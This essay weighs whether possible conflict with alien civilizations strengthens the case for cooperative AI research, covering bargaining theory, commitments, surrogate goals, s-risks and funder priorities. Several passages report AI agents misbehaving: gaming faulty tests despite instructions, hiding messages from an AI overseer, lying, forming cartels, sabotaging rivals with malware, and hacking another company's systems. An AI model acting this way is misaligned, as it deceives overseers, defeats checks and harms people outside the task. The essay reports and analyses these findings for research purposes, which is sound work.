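# Does possible conflict with alien civilizations strengthen the case for cooperative AI research?

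## The question and the ideas behind it

Cooperative AI is a field of research on helping AI systems, and the people who use them, reach and keep agreements that benefit all sides. Most people who do or fund this work make a near-term case for it, based on dangers on Earth in the coming years. AI systems that act for rival companies or states may bargain badly, threaten one another or fight. A few people add a cosmic case. AI systems descended from ours may spread through space and one day meet AI systems that another civilization built, and the outcome may depend on how well the two sides can strike a deal.

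Suppose a charitable funder has three applications but money for only one grant. One team wants to build a test of how AI agents bargain with each other in online markets. Another wants to work out how two AI systems with no shared history, designer or court could make promises that the other side believes. The third wants to speed up vaccines against new pandemics. Should the possibility of meeting aliens in the far future change which team gets the money?

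### What cooperative AI research studies

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) proposed the field and listed the skills it should study: understanding what others want and can do, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. In one example, a car in busy traffic needs to cross several lanes. Another driver will make room, but only if the car will keep moving and not settle in her lane. Both gain if the car can make a promise she believes.

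Bargaining can fail even when both parties want a deal, because more than one deal is usually possible. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give the example of several parties who could split a resource in different ways and may end up in conflict if their demands are incompatible. Some researchers hope to limit the damage with safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no party worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone.

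To make a commitment is to bind one's future conduct in a way that others can believe. Hammond and colleagues mention the hypothesis that Germany's worry about a rising Russia did much to bring on the First World War. If Russia had been able to commit to not expanding its influence, the war might not have come. But the ability to make believable promises also makes threats more believable. A ransomware gang, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, earns more if victims trust it to restore the files. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, an automated system to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. Perimeter made retaliation credible, but it left little chance of calling off a launch once triggered. Research that makes commitment easier therefore does not always make conflict between states rarer, and the same would be true between civilizations.

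AI systems differ most from human negotiators in how they could verify each other. An AI system is software, so another party could in principle read its code, or run it many times on test cases, before deciding whether to trust it. It could also bind itself to erase a secret, which no human can do at will. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues still described reading another system's code as a theoretical idea without practical applications.

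Cooperation is a different problem from alignment, which means making an AI system do what its owner wants. Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as "vertical", since it concerns a human in charge and a machine that serves, and cooperation as "horizontal", since it concerns several parties whose wishes all count. Solving alignment does not guarantee cooperation, just as two heirs with perfectly loyal lawyers can still spend the whole estate in court. Hammond and colleagues argue that capable AI agents that are faithful to their owners can still produce arbitrarily bad outcomes, however similar their goals are.

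Cooperative AI also takes each party's basic preferences as given rather than trying to make anyone kinder. This matters for conflict with aliens because nobody on Earth will choose what an alien civilization wants. Hammond and colleagues warn that when independent, self-interested developers build the agents, a remedy is unlikely to help if it relies on changing every agent's goals or on every agent learning in the same way. They have companies in mind, but the warning applies even more strongly to builders in different galaxies. Still, common ground may not be hard to find. Dafoe and colleagues point to a classification of the 144 simplest games, in which two players each have two options and a strict ranking of the results. In the overwhelming majority of these games, the players have at least some interest in common.

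### Conflict, suffering and civilizations in space

Costly conflict is conflict whose outcome is worse for every party than some agreement they could have made. For example, two firms might each spend more on a patent suit than the patent is worth. Hammond and colleagues use the word "conflict" a little more broadly. They apply it to any outcome where the parties' interests are partly opposed and one party could have done better without making the others worse off. Their definition covers wars and lawsuits, and also the depletion of a shared natural resource.

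Some funders worry about costly conflict more because of the suffering it could cause than because of the waste. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, sorts these risks by whether they come from the side effects of some huge project, deliberate harm, or natural processes that nobody steps in to stop. Conflict leads most directly to deliberate harm. For example, an AI system might threaten to torment a vast number of digital minds unless its rival gives way, then carry out the threat when the rival refuses. DiGiovanni notes that philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer at all. Nothing on this scale has happened. The nearest precedent in the guide is factory farming, with about 70 billion land animals killed for meat each year by 2020.

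Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. Someone with such a view might choose to spare a few people agony rather than bring many happy people into existence. Most of these views also leave room for other values, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016). The Center researches how to reduce s-risks, and its 2020 research agenda is about conflict between AI systems. DiGiovanni grants that the worst s-risks look much less likely than human extinction. How much weight a funder should give them therefore depends on how much worse than extinction the funder thinks they are.

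A grant made today is unlikely to affect a meeting with aliens in the far future unless something carries its effects forward. The usual candidate is lock-in, in which the values, decision rules or commitments of an AI system or civilization become fixed for a very long time. For example, an AI system could gain control of Earth and copy its goals unchanged into every successor. DiGiovanni's reason to expect something like this is that a system that judges its plans by its present goals will generally tend to choose plans that keep later versions of itself pursuing those goals.

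Lock-in is also the standard reply to the problem of cluelessness, which is that we have no reasoned basis for saying whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. If the world will soon settle into one of several lasting states, a funder only has to predict which state a grant makes more likely, not what happens afterward. But DiGiovanni concedes that it may be very hard to tell which of these states is more dangerous.

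An expanding civilization is one that spreads through space and keeps what it reaches, for instance by sending machines from star to star that build more machines from the material they find. Researchers call these civilizations "grabby", and several have modelled how common they might be. A meeting is the first contact between two expanding civilizations, each probably run by AI systems. The online essay *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* hypothesizes that if our civilization never expanded, others would eventually take most of what ours would have taken. If so, how our descendants behave in space, including toward their neighbours, would matter more, and how much of it they occupy would matter less.

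### How funders compare problems

A vaccine project and a theory of promises between machines have no common unit, so funders often fall back on three rough factors: scale, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, gives each factor a definition such that the three multiply to the good that one more dollar does:

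$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The first factor on the right-hand side is scale, which is how much better the world would be without the problem. The second is tractability, the share of the problem that a given increase in effort would solve. The third is neglectedness, which matters because an extra dollar is a larger proportional increase where less money has been spent. 80,000 Hours compares global health, which receives about 300 billion dollars a year, with efforts against factory farming, which receive under 100 million, and concludes that factory farming is over a thousand times more neglected. High scores on two factors are not enough if the third is very low. For example,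 ageing causes almost two thirds of ill health and few institutes work on it directly, but many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, applies the same test to its grants, calling the criteria importance, neglectedness and tractability.

The possibility of conflict with alien civilizations bears mainly on the problem's scale, which is easy to miscount. If a funder widens the problem from "conflict between AI systems on Earth" to "conflict between AI systems anywhere, ever", its scale becomes enormous, but its tractability, the share of it that another year of research would solve, shrinks. 80,000 Hours warns that redrawing a problem's borders can make it look more or less pressing, and asks people to use one definition throughout. The figure that matters is the product of scale and tractability, which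 is the extra good this particular grant could be expected to do at a meeting with an alien civilization.

The guide's scoring system gives a rough sense of how large the cosmic case would have to be to make a noticeable difference. Two more points mean ten times the impact. If the cosmic case were worth as much as the near-term case, the field's total score would rise by 2 × log₁₀ 2, or about 0.6 of a point. If it were worth a tenth as much, the score would rise by less than 0.1. 80,000 Hours calls the impact figures behind its scores extremely approximate, so the cosmic case would probably have to be several times as large as the near-term case to stand out from the error, at least when comparing whole fields.

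### What a second reason can change

Back to the funder, with some invented numbers for the good that each project would do per dollar.

| Project | Near-term case alone | Cosmic case adds half to both AI projects | Cosmic case adds 1 to the market test and 4 to the work on promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Test of AI agents in markets | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Promises between AI strangers | 8 | 12 | 12 |

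The vaccines rank first on the near-term case alone. If the cosmic case raises the value of all cooperative AI work by the same factor, the market test moves ahead of the vaccines, but the two AI projects stay in the same order. So a second reason can raise the value of a whole field relative to other fields without helping us choose between projects within it.

It can also do the reverse, as in the last column. Vaccines still rank first there, but a funder limited to cooperative AI would now fund the work on promises instead of the market test. This happens when one project's cosmic benefits are much larger than the other's. A test of online markets may well be obsolete within a few years, whereas a result about trust between strangers might still apply to aliens. The added number could also be negative, because a better understanding of commitment may help whoever wants to make threats.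 The Cooperative AI Foundation says it wants progress on skills that raise everyone's welfare to outpace progress on skills that are equally useful for coercion, because of this danger.

The table includes no value from possible alien encounters for vaccines, which makes the comparison unfair. Preventing a collapse of civilization also affects whether anyone from Earth survives to meet aliens, and a funder who counts effects on such encounters for one application ought to count them for all.

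The remaining possibility is that the second reason changes nothing, because the same work would happen anyway. If there is a nine in ten chance that another funder will pay for the research on promises, the grant is worth about a tenth as much, 1.2 instead of 12, and any cosmic bonus shrinks by the same factor. DiGiovanni makes this point about s-risks in general. Less political polarization might reduce them, but many people already work on polarization for the sake of better government, so the problem is less neglected than a count of s-risk researchers would suggest. The Cooperative AI Foundation likewise gives low priority to questions that several groups are already racing to answer. The cosmic case also changes nothing for a funder who would have chosen the same project on near-term grounds.

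There are three views on the funder's choice. The first is that conflict between AI systems on Earth is reason enough for cooperative AI research, so funders do not need the argument about aliens. The second is that possible meetings between civilizations strengthen the case, either for the whole field or for certain projects in it. The third is that the argument about aliens is too speculative to guide decisions at all. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how likely a meeting is and how far off, whether advanced AI systems would avoid damaging conflict without help, whether anything done now could still matter by the time of a meeting, and how much money and labour the field already receives.

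## The view that conflict between AI systems on Earth is reason enough

The people who founded cooperative AI research argued for it from traffic, pandemics, war and blackmail, not from any meeting with aliens.

### Where the near-term case began

Dafoe and colleagues built their case on the examples of self-driving cars, which have to share the road with people and with each other, and COVID-19, which by their estimate killed millions of people and cost tens of trillions of dollars. Every country would gain from shared disease surveillance and pooled medical reserves. But countries have to agree on who pays, report outbreaks they would rather hide, and keep their promises to share supplies in a crisis, when the pressure to break them is greatest. Dafoe and colleagues used the pandemic to show how much better cooperation could eventually be worth, though they did not expect AI researchers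 to start with problems of this size.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda from earlier the same year, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), focuses much more on danger. It considers AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such systems, or people using them, might fight, extort one another or carry out threats, and Clifton expects the losses from failed bargaining to grow as the parties become more powerful.

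Clifton starts from three explanations that the political scientist James Fearon gave for why intelligent parties go to war even when a deal would leave both better off. The parties may not trust each other to keep a settlement. They may have private information about their own strength, and reasons to exaggerate it. Or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide.

Clifton gives little weight to indivisible prizes as a cause of war, using an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries want a territory worth *d* to each of them. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and war would do damage worth *c* to each side. Fighting is then worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. Now suppose both trust a war simulator in which the first country wins with the same probability. They can let a single run decide who gets the territory,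 which is worth *pd* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* to the second. If the territory is worth 100, the first country's chance of winning is 60% and war does damage worth 20 to each side, then fighting is worth 40 and 20, while the simulation is worth 60 and 40. Both do better on average, even though one will end up with nothing. The scheme fails only if the countries disagree about the odds, which is a problem of private information, or if the loser refuses to hand over the territory, which is a problem of trust.

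The danger remains even if AI systems can make believable commitments, because it can matter who commits first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. Clifton worries that AI systems could race to commit to threats in this way. Transparency helps each side notice that the other is about to commit, but it also makes committing first more useful, because a commitment does little if the other side can't see it.

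One of the agenda's more unusual proposals is the surrogate goal, an idea from the researcher Tobias Baumann and an example of a safe Pareto improvement. Suppose an AI system protects people whom an extortionist might threaten. The system could adopt an extra goal, such as preserving a stock of worthless digital tokens, and respond to threats against the tokens just as it would to threats against people. If the tokens are slightly easier to threaten, a rational extortionist will threaten them instead. Clifton illustrates this with the payoffs below, where the first number in each pair is the target's and the second is the threatener's.

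| | Threat against people | Threat against the tokens | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

The threatener never does worse by threatening the tokens. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses nothing that it really values. But the threatener must believe that the target will treat the tokens as if they mattered, and Clifton expects that advanced AI systems will find it hard to prove their goals. The target might also be tempted to adopt another surrogate to protect the tokens, and then another to protect that one, giving up more each time.

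### Other civilizations in the 2020 agenda

Clifton does not describe a meeting between civilizations in the main text. The closest passage, on decision theory, is about agents so far apart that neither can affect the other.

The passage starts from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people, chosen for their skill at reasoning, each choose C or D without talking to the others. Choosing C gives every other player 2 dollars, and choosing D gives the chooser 5. A player therefore always earns 5 dollars more by choosing D, whatever the others do. But everyone gets 38 dollars if they all choose C, and only 5 if they all choose D. A player who expects the others to reason in the same way might therefore choose C, taking that choice as evidence that the others will too.

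Clifton considers it plausible that the universe is infinite. If it is, AI systems may be able to cooperate with distant agents based on the same reasoning, without exchanging messages. He thinks so much could be gained or lost that getting AI systems to handle such problems correctly may matter even more than giving them the right goals. He also lists unsolved problems, such as how to learn about agents one cannot observe, and asks only for further study.

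The agenda did include considerations on a cosmic scale, but they differ from the argument about conflict with alien civilizations. Unlike two civilizations that meet, Clifton's distant agents cannot observe, bargain with or attack each other. One could also reject the reasoning about distant agents and keep everything in the agenda about threats, bargaining and commitment, since those parts assume only that there will be powerful AI systems on Earth.

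### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report based the near-term case on AI agents that people were already building. Hammond and colleagues aimed to support each risk with a real event, earlier research or a new experiment. They sorted failures by the agents' objectives and how we want the agents to behave.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. They then put the two on the same simulated road. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The trained pair failed in 31, although each driver was following a good rule.

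Conflict arises between agents with different goals. The GovSim experiment put 15 language models in charge of shared resources, including a lake with a limited stock of fish. The best models prevented collapse only 54% of the time. Hammond and colleagues compare this result with earlier work in which overuse by one agent often led the others to take more. They also cite a war game in which all five language models escalated in some form, although peaceful options were available.

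Collusion means that agents cooperate when we want them to compete. In 2017 many German petrol stations began using software that adjusts prices in response to competitors and other data. Where two stations shared a market, profit margins rose by 28%, probably because the programs learned to keep prices high together. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a program that optimizes only for profit can learn not to compete when competing is less profitable.

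Improvements in AI affect the three failures differently. Miscoordination should become less common, because when agents want the same thing and can talk, one can announce a plan and the rest can follow it. Secret cooperation may become easier. In one test that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-2 could not hide messages from an AI overseer at all, while GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time and GPT-4 did so 26% of the time.

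Bargaining failures may also persist, because they come from the parties' incentives, not a lack of skill. Suppose a seller has no use for an item, and a buyer values it at either 100 or 40, with equal odds. The seller cannot tell which, and can name only one price. Asking 40 always brings in 40, while asking 100 brings in 100 half the time, or 50 on average. The seller does best to ask 100, so half the time there is no sale, even though both would have gained from a price of 20 or 30. A more intelligent seller would do the same. The sale might still happen if the buyer could prove what the item is worth to them, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better able than people to offer such proof, since others could inspect their code.

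### Evidence from 2026

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced AI agents as relatively rare, but they expected personal assistants to bring many more. One of their examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later. By November 2026, agents that plan, use tools and act with little human direction had become ubiquitous in modern work, according to *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026).

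Vaid studied whether such agents pick up cheating from each other in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and preregistered each experiment by recording its plan before seeing the results. The agents wrote code for problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could honestly accept the failure or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

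When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who saw the cheats still went on to cheat.

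Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The proportion of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

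These results support Hammond and colleagues' earlier claim that testing AI agents one at a time misses how they behave together. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, which leaves open how often cheating would start by itself. It does sometimes start without being planted, as in the case reported in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Vaid's study is much less informative about bargaining, because the agents had nothing to divide and no reason to threaten each other.

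There is some laboratory evidence of conflict between AI agents whose goals clash. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents a shared codebase and slightly different instructions, such as to translate it into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. In a simulated business competition, Anthropic's Claude model lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training meant to protect the model against hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out.

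The real incidents that Anderson discusses mostly involved too much cooperation. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and used file names to set up a hidden message board where they shared methods of attack. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for the test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. In another case, hackers divided a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Collusion and the misuse of groups of agents have therefore already caused trouble outside the laboratory, while the evidence for destructive conflict between AI agents still comes mainly from experiments.

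Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns against focusing only on collusion. Training agents to defer to a group may encourage collusion, while training them to stick to their own task may encourage fights. Developers will have to manage both risks, so the near-term case has some force even for a funder who thinks wars between AI systems are unlikely.

### Why benefits at a meeting might come free

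Supporters of the near-term case have rarely needed to discuss aliens, but they could argue that the risk of conflict between AI systems on Earth already justifies funding the research. Its results can be checked soon, while researchers still have time to correct their mistakes. Any benefit in an encounter with another civilization would require no extra funding, and funders would not need to estimate its size before making a grant.

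Suppose that, per dollar, a cooperative AI project does *N* good on Earth and *C* good at a meeting with an alien civilization, while the best alternative does *B* good on Earth. If *N* is greater than *B*, then *N* + *C* is also greater than *B* for any *C* of zero or more. The alternative may also have cosmic benefits, as the vaccine project might, but the cooperative AI project still does more good if those benefits are no larger than *C*.

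The point about checking results is strong. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. A researcher with a better idea for a warning could test it the same way. Someone who designs a method for bargaining with aliens will probably never learn whether it worked, so a wrong idea could survive unnoticed for a long time.

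But the argument assumes that *C* is not negative, and Clifton shares the worry that research on commitment could help people make threats. On Earth, institutions limit some of the damage. He notes, for example, that the law typically does not let a blackmailer arrange to be jailed for failing to carry out a threat. Two civilizations that meet in space may have no such law between them, so the same research could be useful on Earth but harmful when they meet.

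The funder also gets the cosmic benefits without a sacrifice only if the project it would have chosen anyway provides them. If the best project on near-term grounds would not help in a meeting with an alien civilization, the funder would have to choose a worse near-term project to get any cosmic benefit. The funder faces much the same choice between the market test and the work on promises.

### Whether work on today's agents carries over

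A funder who wants results soon has a reason to prefer experiments on the agents that exist now, but we may learn little from those experiments about far more capable systems. Less than two years after Hammond and colleagues published their driving experiment with GPT-3.5, Vaid was testing a model called gpt-5.6. Even models from the same year can behave very differently. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested became more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If a finding does not carry over from one company's model to another's, we have little reason to expect it to hold for the models either company builds in the distant future.

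Clifton expected transformative AI to be designed quite differently from the systems of 2020, but gave two reasons to experiment on those systems anyway. Some of their features may persist, in which case the experiments would bear directly on future systems. Even if none do, the work could lay the groundwork for studying more advanced systems. The second reason is easier to accept for methods, such as ways to test a group of agents together, than for findings about how often agents cheat.

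Some solutions work on Earth because the agents have a lot in common. Clifton describes a program that reads its opponent's code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own, and otherwise refuses. Two copies of this program will cooperate even in a game where each would normally do better by cheating the other. That could help agents that run the same software, but two civilizations are unlikely to have written the same program independently. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents derived from the same underlying model may find it easier to predict each other. They also hope that human laws and oversight will restrain agents in some settings. Civilizations meeting for the first time would have neither a shared underlying model nor human oversight to rely on.

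Other parts of the near-term work depend much less on who the parties are. The seller's problem arises for anyone who has to make a demand without knowing what the other side would accept. Powell's simulated war and surrogate goals also apply to any parties that can verify what they need to know about each other. Clifton proposed work on these subjects because of powerful AI systems on Earth, so a funder can justify it without considering aliens.

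How much the possibility of alien conflict could change a near-term funder's choices therefore depends on how far ahead that funder is already looking. A funder who worries about threats between transformative AI systems may already want to pay for the theory most likely to help in a meeting with aliens. A funder who mainly wants safer agents next year may not, and is more likely to choose differently once aliens are considered. The theory could disappoint both. Clifton concedes that formal tools may be of limited use for understanding the AI systems people actually build, particularly if nobody can follow those systems' reasoning.

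## The view that meetings between civilizations strengthen the case

A few researchers think that the possibility of meeting another civilization should count in favour of cooperative AI research, even for people who already accept the near-term case. Most of them make only part of the argument, often in a few paragraphs of a work about something else. Put together, it goes like this:

1. If our civilization expands through space, it will probably meet other expanding civilizations.
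2. By then, AI systems will run both sides.
3. The meeting could end in trade or in ruinous conflict.
4. Much of the value or suffering in the reachable universe may depend on which of these happens.
5. Some traits of the AI systems that humans build will become permanent early on, perhaps including how they bargain.
6. Research done now can therefore change how the meeting turns out.

The expectation that civilizations will meet comes from models of how they spread. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues built a simple model of "grabby" civilizations and fitted it to the available data. Tristan Cook extended the model in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022) and found that the chance of a meeting depends heavily on how one reasons from the fact that humans exist.

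Cook also expects humanity to hand control of its future to an AI system, by design or by accident, and presumes that AI systems will control the other expanding civilizations too. The economist Wim Naudé likewise argues that any advanced alien civilization we encounter will probably be an AI. But Naudé also recommends speeding up AI development as a precaution. That makes sense if strength will decide what happens when civilizations meet, whereas cooperative AI research is more useful if the two sides can bargain.

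Clifton's 2020 agenda did not discuss meetings between civilizations, but a later work by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni discusses them briefly. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* gives war between civilizations as one example of catastrophic conflict between AI systems. They assume that the expected losses from such conflicts are large enough to be worth thinking about, and say they will not argue for this. The claim that a great deal depends on the outcome therefore needs support from elsewhere.

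Cook adds the last step of the argument, which is that if an AI system's values, decision theory or commitments become permanent, people who influence its design could make conflict with other civilizations less likely. Cook points to Clifton's agenda for ways to do this.

### Why civilizations might trade

*Value handshakes*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, quotes an example from the writer Scott Alexander. Humans build an AI to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two AIs meet, each has reasons not to fight. It might lose and be wiped out. Even if it wins, it will have used material for weapons that it could have made into paperclips or thumbtacks, and it may be too weak to resist a third party. It also cannot know what the loser might destroy before being defeated. A "values handshake" is a deal that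 serves both goals and avoids these risks and losses. The reasoning is the same as in Powell's simulated war, and neither side needs to care about the other's goal.

Anders Sandberg, who studied very long-range futures at Oxford University, explored such deals in a talk, *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*. Jim Buhler, who writes about what aliens might value, recommends it for its stories of successful cooperation between civilizations whose values have nothing to do with each other. According to Aaron King's summary of the talk, several things could stop a war in space:

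- **Flat borders and nearly equal technology.** Each civilization spreads outward as a growing sphere. If two of them start at the same time and spread at the same speed, they meet along a flat border halfway between their homes, and neither surrounds the other. If one starts later, the border curves around it, and its neighbour can presumably attack from more directions.
- **An advantage for the defender.** Distance gives a target time to move. A missile that takes months to arrive is easy to avoid, and one that takes thousands of years is easier still.
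- **Scorched earth.** If the defender can ruin a region before losing it, the attacker has less to gain from invading.

Mutually assured destruction, which helped deter nuclear war on Earth, does not work on a large enough scale, presumably because no attack could reach every part of a civilization that occupies many galaxies.

Sandberg also thought that civilizations would be more likely to trade information or services than raw materials, since shipping matter between galaxies would not be worthwhile. But information can't travel faster than light, so a civilization that sends its best science across ten million light years must wait at least twenty million years for payment. The buyer, having already received the science, may see no reason to pay. The funder's second applicant, the team studying promises between AI strangers, is working on this problem.

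If Sandberg is right about what deters war, cooperative AI research may have fewer wars to prevent, but it could still make a lot of trade possible. The conditions he describes also protect territory better than they protect against extortion. A civilization could extort its neighbour from its own side of the border by creating digital minds and threatening to torment them, and neither distance nor the defender's advantage would stop it.

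### How much might depend on a meeting

Magnus Vinding makes the broadest case for taking aliens into account in *Cosmic AI Safety*. He thinks encounters between expanding civilizations could conceivably be the most ethically important events in the universe. If so, even a slight influence on them could be the most important effect we have. But he argues only that our effects on other powerful actors in the universe are plausibly a key consideration, especially when people design AI systems whose values may last, and this claim does not depend on such encounters.

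Some of the possibilities Vinding lists involve no meeting between equals. A powerful civilization might expand without being visible, so it could already be here. Our AI systems would then face one vastly stronger civilization, and even a marginal influence on it could matter because it controls so much. Bargaining skill would probably be less useful than in Alexander's example, because our side would have little to offer or withhold. Vinding also reports Hanson's suggestion that we might affect aliens even if humanity died out. Several civilizations might have observed Earth before they observed each other, and what they know about us could help them coordinate.

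These possibilities make Vinding's claim harder to refute than the six-step argument, because the claim could still be true even if we learned that no two expanding civilizations will ever meet. But they also make it less useful to a funder choosing between research projects. Vinding recommends studying how future AI systems could interact better with other civilizations, and leaves open how to do that.

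Buhler asks more specific questions in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*. Like Cook, Buhler expects AI systems to be the ones that meet, and poses three questions about them:

1. What would happen when our AI system meets theirs? Would they cooperate or fight, and in what way?
2. Is it better for humanity to colonize our corner of the universe than for aliens to do it? What does the answer imply about the importance of preventing human extinction?
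3. If aliens may fill that region with things we care about, for good or ill, should humanity concentrate on something they will neglect?

The question about cooperation bears directly on cooperative AI research, while the question about who colonizes our region affects the value of the projects it competes with for money. Preventing a pandemic from destroying civilization has a cosmic benefit only if our descendants would use space better than whoever took it instead. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* hypothesizes that others would take most of the space we left, and that our civilization would produce about as much value as theirs. If both are true, people who care about the far future have less reason to prevent extinction and more reason to improve how our civilization behaves if it expands. The vaccine project would then lose most of its cosmic benefit,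 but the work on promises would keep its cosmic benefit.

Buhler thinks all three answers depend heavily on what the aliens value, and knew of nobody working on that. Predicting alien values seems no harder to Buhler than modelling how aliens spread, and biologists already study how evolution might work on other planets. A reader replied that an AI system descended from ours would be far better than us at working out what aliens want, so we could leave the problem to it. This is a good reply about prediction, which the AI could do later, but a weaker one about traits that the AI could not or would not change by then.

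Cooperative AI research also depends less on predicting alien values than Buhler's other two questions do. It takes the parties' preferences as given, and a good method for making promises should work for civilizations with many different goals. Predictions would still help with some choices, such as whether to prepare mainly for trade or for threats.

### Why threats matter more to suffering-focused funders

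A war and a carried-out threat can both leave everyone worse off, but they do different kinds of damage. Suppose two civilizations dispute a region that could support 100 units of happiness. A war would reduce that to 80. If one side instead carried out a threat to torment digital minds, it would create 20 units of suffering. A funder who gives happiness and suffering equal weight would count either outcome as a loss of 20.

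Some suffering-focused funders would count them very differently. DiGiovanni describes a view called the Asymmetry, on which it is bad to create someone whose life contains more suffering than happiness, but at best neutral to create someone whose life contains more happiness than suffering. On this view, preventing happy lives is not a loss, so the only loss from the war is any suffering it causes directly, while the loss from the carried-out threat is still 20.

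Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* makes a similar distinction about extortion. The victim loses resources if it gives in, and the result can be extremely bad if it refuses and the threat is carried out. Surrogate goals, like the worthless tokens in Clifton's example, address only the second problem, since the victim may still give up resources to protect them.

Losing resources to extortion can be harmful from a suffering-focused point of view. Baumann notes that extortion can make a malicious agent more powerful, and the agent might use that power to cause suffering. This harm is still less direct, and it is much smaller if the extortionist only wants more paperclips.

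The difference affects whether a funder should plan for neighbours at all. Cook built a toy model in which our influence on the future grows with the amount of space our descendants control. Since war reduces that amount on average, less is at stake for us in a universe with dangerous neighbours than in one where we are alone. Under this model, someone who wants to maximize total welfare and thinks war likely enough should act as if we were alone. Cook offers the model only as an illustration. It assumes that we have the same influence whether or not a war happens, although cooperative AI research aims to make costly conflict less likely. It also counts war only as lost space. If conflict can also create suffering, a suffering-focused funder may have the most at stake in universes with dangerous neighbours.

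Buhler suggests that conflict involving great suffering would be relatively unlikely if alien AI systems cared about suffering more than ours did. That seems right for threats from the aliens. But people threaten what their victims care about, so an AI that cares about suffering is also an attractive target for one that does not. In Baumann's example, an AI system has learned human preferences, so an extortionist threatens to kill people. Compassion on one side is therefore not enough to prevent such threats, and may even determine what form they take.

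Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni say that the case for working on conflict between AI systems seems stronger for people who prioritize reducing s-risks. People without suffering-focused views may still accept part of that case, since DiGiovanni points out that most moral views support preventing severe suffering even when they differ on what is good. A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, can still prioritize a flourishing future if the suffering is unlikely enough.

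### Why some decisions may have to come early

Cook's reason for acting early is that an AI system may keep the values or commitments it starts with. Sandberg gave another reason in the 80,000 Hours interview *Anders Sandberg on the best things possible in our universe*. In a civilization that spans many galaxies, news of a deal with aliens would take a billion years to get from one side to the other, and by then the other side might have made a conflicting deal. Sandberg therefore thinks a civilization probably needs to agree on some standards before it expands.

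For example, one end of our civilization might promise its alien neighbours to stop at a certain border while the far end, unaware of the promise, sells the territory beyond it to someone else. Neither end would have acted dishonestly, but the neighbours would have good reason not to trust the next offer. A rule adopted before the ships left, such as a limit on what each part may promise for the whole, could prevent this.

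Sandberg's argument does not require an AI system's values to stay the same forever, because distance alone makes some agreements hard to reach later. But "before expansion" could be long after today's research, and AI systems might write the rules. Sandberg shows why somebody should settle these questions early, but Cook's argument is needed to explain why people working now should help settle them.

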